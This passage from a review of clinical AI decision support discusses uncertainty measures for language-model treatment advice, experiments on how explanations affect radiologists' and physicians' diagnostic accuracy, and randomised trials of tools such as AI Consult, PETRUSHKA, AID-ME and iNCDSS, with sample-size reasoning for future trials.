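Six of the ten answers recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor, so agreement on the class is 60%. The shares of the four classes are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives a semantic entropy of 1.09. If the software compared exact wording instead, and all ten answers were worded differently, the entropy would be 2.30, the maximum for ten answers.

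The grouping also depends on the decision. If two answers are grouped only when each implies the other, empagliflozin and dapagliflozin belong in separate groups, and "an SGLT2 inhibitor" forms a third because it doesn't imply either drug. Agreement on the most common answer then falls to 30% and the entropy rises to 1.70. The 60% figure is more useful to a doctor who is choosing a drug class.

The other two methods could give quite different figures for the same patient. In the first answer, which recommends empagliflozin after a paragraph of reasons, the model might state 90% confidence and assign the drug's name a token probability of 0.98. A doctor who saw only that answer and those two figures would not know that four of the ten answers recommended another drug class.

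Ten answers give only a rough estimate of how often the model would repeat a recommendation. If six of the ten agree, the share over unlimited repetitions could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Agreement also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. At a temperature of zero, the ten answers would be nearly identical, so agreement would be close to 100% whether or not the advice was good.

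Even at a sensible temperature, agreement shows only how consistently the model answers. Suppose the patient once had ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood that SGLT2 inhibitors can make more likely, but the record doesn't mention it. All ten answers could wrongly recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor, just as an ensemble of networks can share an error caused by hidden confounding. Generating more answers wouldn't correct the error, but asking the patient about past ketoacidosis might.

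Disagreement is also ambiguous. The answers may vary because the model has little relevant information, or because several drugs are reasonable.

### Calibration on treatment questions

Savage, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the three methods in *Large language model uncertainty proxies*, testing GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 on open-ended questions about diagnosis and treatment. Agreement between repeated answers was best at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models' stated confidence was consistently too high.

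The researchers measured agreement between answers in two ways. The first method converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. Its AUC was 0.68 to 0.79, but its scores were poorly calibrated. The second used a GPT model to judge whether answers agreed. Its AUC was slightly lower, at 0.66 to 0.74, but its scores matched the observed accuracy well without adjustment.

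A hospital with its own reference cases could use them to correct poorly calibrated scores. If experts had accepted the advice in 90 of 200 earlier cases with 60% agreement, the software could display 45% for the diabetes patient. The display should also state that 45% is the chance that experts would accept the advice, not the chance that the patient will do well on the drug.

With an AUC of 0.79, many wrong answers still get high scores. As in the income study, such scores could make wrong advice harder to reject, so a clinician might be safer with no figure than with an overconfident one. The four models Savage and colleagues tested are now several generations old. A newer model may be more accurate, but its stated confidence could still be wrong, so a developer would have to test its calibration again.

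### Recognising when the record is incomplete

A low confidence figure doesn't tell a clinician what information is missing. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe ConfiDx, a diagnostic system that tries to identify what is missing. They further trained open-source language models on diagnostic criteria and annotated clinical notes, some of which didn't contain enough evidence for a definite diagnosis. The system learned to recognise such notes and explain the uncertainty, as well as to give a diagnosis and its reasons. It did better at these tasks than the comparison models.

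An explanation of this kind might be that a patient meets two of three required criteria and the record contains no result for the third. This is easier to act on than "70% confident", because the clinician can order the missing test. The egRUE method couldn't identify such a gap.

The approach could help with treatment decisions where a guideline sets clear conditions, such as a minimum level of kidney function for a drug. A system could withhold its recommendation until it had the kidney test result. But many choices between drugs have no agreed checklist, and even a complete checklist wouldn't settle which of two suitable drugs works better for the patient. If the guideline didn't mention frailty, the system might not detect that information about the patient's frailty was missing.

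### A randomised trial of management decisions

In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues tested whether a chatbot helps doctors decide what to do for a patient. They recruited 92 American doctors in internal, family and emergency medicine and randomly assigned half to use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. The other half had only the usual resources. The doctors answered open-ended questions about five vignettes, and the researchers scored their answers against criteria that experts had agreed on.

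The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that physicians using GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about 119 seconds longer per case. In the version of the study published in Nature Medicine in 2025, their scores did not differ significantly from those of GPT-4 alone.

This trial gives better evidence than most studies of recommenders that access to a chatbot can improve treatment decisions, because the physicians were randomly assigned and experts had set the scoring criteria. But it doesn't show why access helped. A physician might have benefited from a reminder to discuss side effects, from the reasons for a recommendation, or from spending two more minutes on the case. No group saw GPT-4's recommendations without its reasons, and the researchers didn't deliberately include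 wrong advice, so the trial can't show whether the written reasons helped physicians avoid mistakes.

The benefit of GPT-4 was less clear in a separate trial by Goh and colleagues, which tested diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access to it gained little from its stronger performance. The gains in the two trials, 6.5 and 2 points, are close enough that the difference could be due to chance, so they don't show that chatbots help more with management than with diagnosis.

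Both trials used written cases. Only trials with patients, such as one in Kenyan clinics, can show whether better scores on written cases lead to better care.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Two experiments published in 2026 tested whether the reasons themselves help, both on diagnosis. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Every case included a short description and one or two scans. One group of radiologists worked alone. The other three saw either GPT-4's standard answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

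Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the standard answer, with an interval from 0.3 to 14.2. After adjustment for differences between the radiologists, such as experience, the gain was 7.0 points and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.081).

Part of the gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when prompted to reason step by step and in 15 when it gave the standard answer. That one extra correct diagnosis could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did significantly better. Among only the cases where every format was equally right or equally wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the standard answer, but the difference wasn't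 significant.

The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify errors. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, and it doesn't support that conclusion when the comparison is with the standard answer:

| GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation | Standard answer | Step-by-step reasoning | First of five diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 90.8% | 87.7% |
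| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | No such cases | 63.3% |
| Both wrong | 30.6% | 30.4% | 80.0% |

Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about equally often with step-by-step reasoning and with the standard answer. However, the step-by-step group made only 92 decisions about wrong diagnoses, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The clearest difference was that the step-by-step group accepted more right diagnoses when the explanation was wrong. This made them more accurate, but it suggests they were not checking the reasoning closely.

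When the first diagnosis in the list of five was wrong, radiologists still gave it in most cases, even though they could see four others. Different cases were wrong in each format, so the comparison between formats is rough, but a ranked list doesn't guarantee that clinicians will consider the alternatives. Recommenders that offer several treatments may have the same problem.

### Written reasons for skin diagnoses

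*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 153 primary care physicians and 623 members of the public. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026 under another title, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Each participant judged 12 photographs of skin and saw an image classifier's prediction with its confidence, a heat map, similar images or a written explanation.

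The classifier made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave GPT-4V the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to explain it. The explanations therefore couldn't describe how the classifier had reached its diagnosis, though they could point to real features in the photograph.

The physicians' accuracy rose by 17.7 percentage points with written explanations, 8.1 points less than with the AI's prediction and confidence alone. The interval for that difference runs from −20.7 to 4.4, so the explanations may have done harm or made no difference, but a large benefit is unlikely. They may have helped in another way, because the physicians' confidence was more closely correlated with their accuracy with written explanations (0.49) than without any AI help (0.08).

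Xu and colleagues also conclude that physicians resisted wrong advice, because their accuracy hardly changed when the classifier was wrong. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe), Xu explains that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI system against their training. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without help, so their accuracy could not fall much. Their accuracy would also stay the same if they replaced their own wrong diagnoses with the classifier's wrong diagnoses. To measure resistance, the researchers would have to report how often physicians adopted the classifier's mistakes.

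The results for the public are easier to interpret because there were only two possible answers, melanoma or a harmless mole:

| Change in accuracy | Prediction and confidence | Written explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points | +4.8 points |
| Classifier wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points | −6.5 points |

Because there were only two options, each point of accuracy lost when the classifier was wrong is a point of extra acceptance of wrong advice. The explanations therefore score 4.8 − 6.5 = −1.7 points on the earlier test for a safety benefit. They made people more likely to follow the classifier's advice but no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Overall accuracy was still 2.9 points higher with explanations than without, because the classifier was right in 10 of every 12 cases. If the effects were the same for a classifier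 that was right less than about 58% of the time, the explanations would lower overall accuracy.

### Why the two experiments may disagree

Step-by-step reasoning seemed to help radiologists, while written explanations seemed to do nothing for primary care physicians or to make them less accurate. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain this:

| | Radiologists | Primary care physicians |
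|---|---|---|
| Information about each case | Short history and scans | Photograph only |
| Source of the diagnosis | GPT-4 | Separate image classifier |
| Instructions for the reasons | Explain step by step | Be as concise as possible |
| Comparison | Short answer, often with a brief rationale | Prediction with a confidence figure |
| Accuracy of the advice | Higher with step-by-step reasoning | Intended to be the same in each group |
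| Estimated effect of the reasons | +7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) | −8.1 points (−20.7 to 4.4) |

The most important difference is in the advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason changed some of its diagnoses, so the radiology experiment tested better advice and longer reasons together. In the dermatology experiment, the diagnosis was fixed before GPT-4V wrote anything, so the comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the text. A developer deciding whether to use step-by-step prompting needs the first kind of experiment, while one deciding whether to show the reasoning to clinicians needs the second.

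Expertise could also matter. A radiologist can check an explanation of a liver scan against the scan and the patient's history, but primary care physicians who rarely recognise a skin disease from a photograph have less knowledge to check an explanation against. This would explain why those physicians gained little from the explanations, but it fits poorly with the claim that their expertise protected them from wrong advice.

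The confidence figure in the dermatology comparison may also have been useful, which would make the written explanations look worse by comparison. The radiologists' standard answer had no such figure but did include a brief rationale, so they weren't comparing an answer with reasons to one without.

Chance could account for much of the disagreement. The two estimates are 15 points apart, only slightly more than the margin of error for the difference between them. If the one extra correct diagnosis explains 5 points of the radiologists' gain, the remaining gap is well within that margin. Neither experiment involved choosing a treatment, so developers of treatment recommenders can't assume that either result will apply.

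### Satisfaction and the quality of the evidence

Radiologists found GPT-4's help about equally useful in every format, though their accuracy differed between formats. Ben Shitrit and colleagues looked for a similar gap in treatment advice. Five hospital physicians without formal training in language models each submitted ten real treatment dilemmas. For their first five dilemmas, the physicians questioned the three systems directly and rated the final answers. For the other five, they rated three machine-written answers and one written by a human researcher, without knowing which was which.

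The median rating for the language models was 4 out of 5 in both stages. Physicians rated the human answers slightly higher for reliability, clarity and new information, but the overall scores for human and model answers weren't significantly different.

Physicians' satisfaction did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the cited literature. The researchers used citation quality as a stand-in for clinical validity and state that they did not evaluate clinical accuracy, so the study can't show that physicians were satisfied with wrong advice. With only five physicians and most ratings close to 4, it could also have missed a real correlation. Several of the researchers work for the study's sponsor, though the analyst hadn't collected the data and didn't know which answers were which.

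The result still gives hospitals a reason not to choose a system by its users' ratings. A physician may like an answer without opening any of its references, and the study's 150 machine-written answers cited more than 1,300 papers in total.

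## What trials in patient care have shown

A recommender that improves doctors' scores on written cases may not improve their patients' health. A written case supplies the relevant facts, and the score measures only the doctor's decision. In a clinic, the record may be incomplete, the patient may stop taking the drug, and many patients recover whatever the doctor prescribes.

Suppose a recommender leads to better treatment for 6 of every 100 patients, and the better treatment prevents a bad outcome in one of every 20 of them. That is 0.3 fewer bad outcomes per 100 patients. If 2% of patients would otherwise have had a bad outcome, the rate falls to 1.7%. A trial of 10,000 patients would probably not detect this change.

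### Separating an explanation from the rest of the tool

Most trials compare clinicians who have a tool with clinicians who don't. To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers have to randomise it separately from the advice, as in the vignette experiments. With patients, such a trial might find these results:

| Group | Bad outcomes |
|---|---|
| Usual care | 20% |
| Advice alone | 17% |
| The same advice with an explanation | 16% |

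The whole tool prevents 4 bad outcomes per 100 patients, and the explanation accounts for 1 of those 4. To test an uncertainty display as well, researchers could give clinicians the advice alone, with the explanation, with the uncertainty display, or with both.

The software should produce its recommendation before the explanation, because asking a language model for reasons can change its answer. It is also safer to randomise clinicians than patients, because a clinician who has read explanations for some patients may apply what they learned to others. But patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so a trial that randomises clinicians needs more patients.

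### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

The largest of these trials tested AI Consult, a tool based on the language model GPT-4o, in 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Nature Medicine, June 2026). They randomised 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of Kenya's primary care. Both groups used the same electronic record system, but only one had AI Consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients.

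AI Consult reads what the clinician enters and comments unprompted on the diagnosis and treatment, so it checks decisions more than it chooses between drugs. It shows green when it has found no problem, yellow for a minor issue and red for a critical concern. Clinicians can read its suggestions, copy parts of them into the record or ignore them.

The colours show how serious a problem would be, not how likely the model is to be right. A dose that the model rated just over 50% likely to be dangerous could show red, and a trivial omission that it rated as certain could show yellow. A green signal might also be wrong, and the colour wouldn't warn the clinician.

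The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Doctors judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw percentages showed more failures with the tool, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the tool group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. If clinics with more failures also had more patients in the tool group, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse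 than it was. The adjusted estimate is more credible but still compatible with no benefit. It corresponds to 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients (range 13 fewer to 1 more).

AI Consult had a clearer effect on the records. In a sample of 2,000 consultations, experts rated treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool (odds ratio 1.71, interval 1.25 to 2.34). Some of that improvement may be in how the plans were written, because clinicians could copy the tool's text into them. The trial found no clear difference in whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly, though spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient with the tool. Running the language model cost about $0.04 per patient.

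Experts also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They considered 918 safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 in full and 573 in part, and the experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases. Because only 82 pieces of advice were not rated safe and appropriate, at least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were to advice that was. Under-reliance therefore seems to have been the more common problem. Forty-two pieces of bad advice are too few to estimate precisely how often clinicians reject bad advice.

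No serious harm was attributed to the tool, but the trial could easily have missed a rare harm. Even if reviewers would have recognised every case, the tool could seriously harm up to about one patient in 1,600 and still plausibly harm none of the 4,693 patients studied. Deaths and hospital admissions were also too rare for a useful comparison, affecting 14 patients in the tool group and 17 in the other (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.30 to 1.94). Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events.

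The clinics belonged to one private network that already audited its clinicians' work, which may have left less room for improvement. Two of the researchers hold stock options in the network. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, gave the network computing credits and technical help but had no role in designing or analyzing the trial.

### PETRUSHKA and the choice of antidepressant

PETRUSHKA, a tool developed by the University of Oxford, compares antidepressants for an individual patient. It combines clinical and demographic information with the patient's preferences, particularly about side effects (University of Oxford, 2026). A trial at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK randomised 540 adults with depression to the tool or usual care.

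The main outcome was whether patients had stopped the prescribed drug for any reason by eight weeks. In the tool group, 41 of 241 had stopped (17%), compared with 69 of 252 in usual care (27%). The adjusted relative risk was 0.62 (interval 0.44 to 0.88). Depression scores at 24 weeks, which measure recovery more directly, were also 1.9 points lower with the tool on a scale from 0 to 27 (interval 0.8 to 3.1).

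That second result is weaker than its narrow interval suggests, because only 258 of the 520 eligible participants had a depression score at 24 weeks. The trial also wasn't double-blind, and patients who know they have received personalised advice may keep taking a drug longer or report feeling better.

An entry in the ISRCTN trial registry describes how patients use the tool in what appears to be a separate PETRUSHKA trial. Patients rate how much they mind common side effects. The tool then shows a short list of drugs with their side effects and predicted efficacy, and the patient chooses one, with the doctor's help if needed. The entry does not mention a margin of error for the predicted efficacy.

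If the 540-patient trial used the same process, its benefit could have come from the predictions, the information about side effects, or the chance to choose. Side effects probably mattered, since 9% of the tool group stopped treatment because of adverse events, compared with 16% of the usual care group. That difference accounts for about 6 of the 10 percentage points by which the tool reduced stopping. A simple list of side effects might have achieved some of this reduction without machine learning.

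### AID-ME and its small control group

In *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues (2025) tested a platform that contains their ten-treatment antidepressant model. The trial randomised 47 clinicians at nine sites in Canada and the United States. Clinicians in the control group received their patients' questionnaire results and training on treatment guidelines. The other group also had the model's predictions and software that applied the guidelines to each patient.

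At the end of the 12-week study, 12 of 42 patients in the platform group (29%) were in remission, compared with none of 19 in the control group. If patients' outcomes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this 29-point difference is about 8 to 44 percentage points. The outcomes may not have been independent because some patients shared a clinician, and the trial's main statistical test did not account for this.

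The researchers would have expected about 10% of the control group to recover. If two of the 19 had recovered, the same test would have given a p-value of about 0.19 instead of 0.01. The trial stopped early because it ran out of money. Clinicians also knew which group they were in when they recruited patients, and those with the platform enrolled 53 while the others enrolled 21. They may have chosen different patients or put more effort into treating them. Many of the researchers worked for or held shares in the company that made the platform.

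*Development and Validation of a Deep-Learning Model for Differential Treatment Benefit Prediction* (Benrimoh, Armstrong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the software showed clinicians a probability of remission for each treatment, alongside the average across all ten. It also listed the five patient characteristics that most influenced a prediction. The probabilities expressed uncertainty about the outcome, but the display gave no range to show uncertainty in the model's estimates.

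A range around each prediction would have been useful, because errors in the predictions could change the ranking of treatments unless they affected all treatments alike. The predicted chance of remission differed by an average of 10.8 percentage points between a patient's best and worst treatments. When the researchers compared predictions with outcomes in groups of patients, the average error was 3.4 points and the largest was 8.7. The listed characteristics explain the predicted chance of remission, but not why one drug ranks above another.

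The model itself may have contributed little to the trial's result. About two-thirds of clinicians opened its predictions at the first visit, 7% at the second, and almost none later, but 47% to 80% opened the guideline software at each visit. The model most often ranked escitalopram first, so a general preference for that drug could have replaced much of its advice. Benrimoh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which part of the platform helped.

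### Learned insulin dosing

Insulin dosing is easier to test because blood sugar responds within hours. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, randomised 149 patients with type 2 diabetes in three Chinese hospitals. For five days, software called iNCDSS recommended the next day's doses for one group, and doctors reviewed them each morning. Senior endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience set the doses for the other group.

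The main outcome was the share of time that a patient's blood sugar stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. It averaged 76.4% with the software and 73.6% with the senior doctors, a difference of 2.7 percentage points after adjustment (interval −2.7 to 8.0). The researchers had decided in advance to call the software non-inferior if the lower end of the interval was above −6. The result met that standard, but it doesn't show that the software was better.

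Doctors accepted 752 of the 760 recommendations (98.9%), so the trial mostly tested the software's doses and can't show whether doctors would have rejected a dangerous one. Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia, but with only 75 patients in the software group, the true rate could have been as high as 4%. Ying and colleagues describe an interface that displays dose recommendations, but they don't say that it gives reasons or a measure of uncertainty.

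Trials in type 1 diabetes have had similar results. *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, found two trials of decision support. In one, with 122 people who used insulin pumps, an automated system was non-inferior to intensive dose adjustment by physicians over six months. The other, with 80 people who injected insulin, found no significant difference in time in range over three months.

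Reinforcement learning has also been tested with patients in this field, whereas the published evaluations of the AI Clinician and OVISS used past cases. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports a five-day trial in which doctors adopted 90.2% of a system's insulin recommendations. All 16 patients received the system's advice, so the trial could test whether the system was practical but not whether it improved on ordinary dosing.

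*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, includes both software that advises a clinician and systems that adjust an insulin pump automatically. We would learn little from pooling these trials, because a benefit from an automatic pump is not evidence of how clinicians use advice.

### How many patients a better trial would need

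None of these trials randomised an explanation or an uncertainty display. Each compared a whole tool or its advice with care that lacked it:

| Tool | Patients analysed | Comparison | Main outcome | Result with the tool and without it | Reasons and uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult | 9,347 | Same record system without the tool | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% and 2.0%; adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) | Written guidance; colours for severity, not uncertainty |
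| PETRUSHKA | 493 | Usual care | Stopping the drug by 8 weeks | 17% and 27%; relative risk 0.62 (0.44 to 0.88) | Side effects and predicted efficacy, according to the registry |
| AID-ME | 61 | Guideline training and questionnaire results | Remission | 29% and 0%; difference 29 points (about 8 to 44) | Five characteristics; probability of remission without a range |
| iNCDSS | 144 | Dosing by senior doctors | Time in target glucose range | 76.4% and 73.6%; difference 2.7 points (−2.7 to 8.0) | None described |

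The AI Consult trial was designed to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Its adjusted result is closer to a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting that, the usual formula gives:

patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.015 × 0.985) ÷ (0.020 − 0.015)² ≈ 10,800

The two groups together would need about 21,600 patients if each patient's outcome were independent. Agweyu and colleagues multiplied their own estimate by 1.5 because patients shared clinicians, and allowed for losing 10% of patients. The same adjustments raise the total to about 36,000. At roughly 90 patients per clinician, as in their plan, the trial would need about 400 clinicians.

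The effect of an explanation would be harder to test, because it is probably only part of a tool's effect. If half of the fall came from the explanation, researchers would have to distinguish a failure rate of 1.75% with advice alone from 1.5% with advice and an explanation. They would need about 80,000 patients, or 134,000 with the same allowances.

Trials with more common outcomes can be much smaller. Suppose 17% of patients stop their antidepressant when a tool gives advice alone, and adding an explanation lowers this to 12%, a drop about half the size of PETRUSHKA's total effect. Researchers could detect that difference with about 1,550 patients, before allowing for missing data and for patients who share a clinician.
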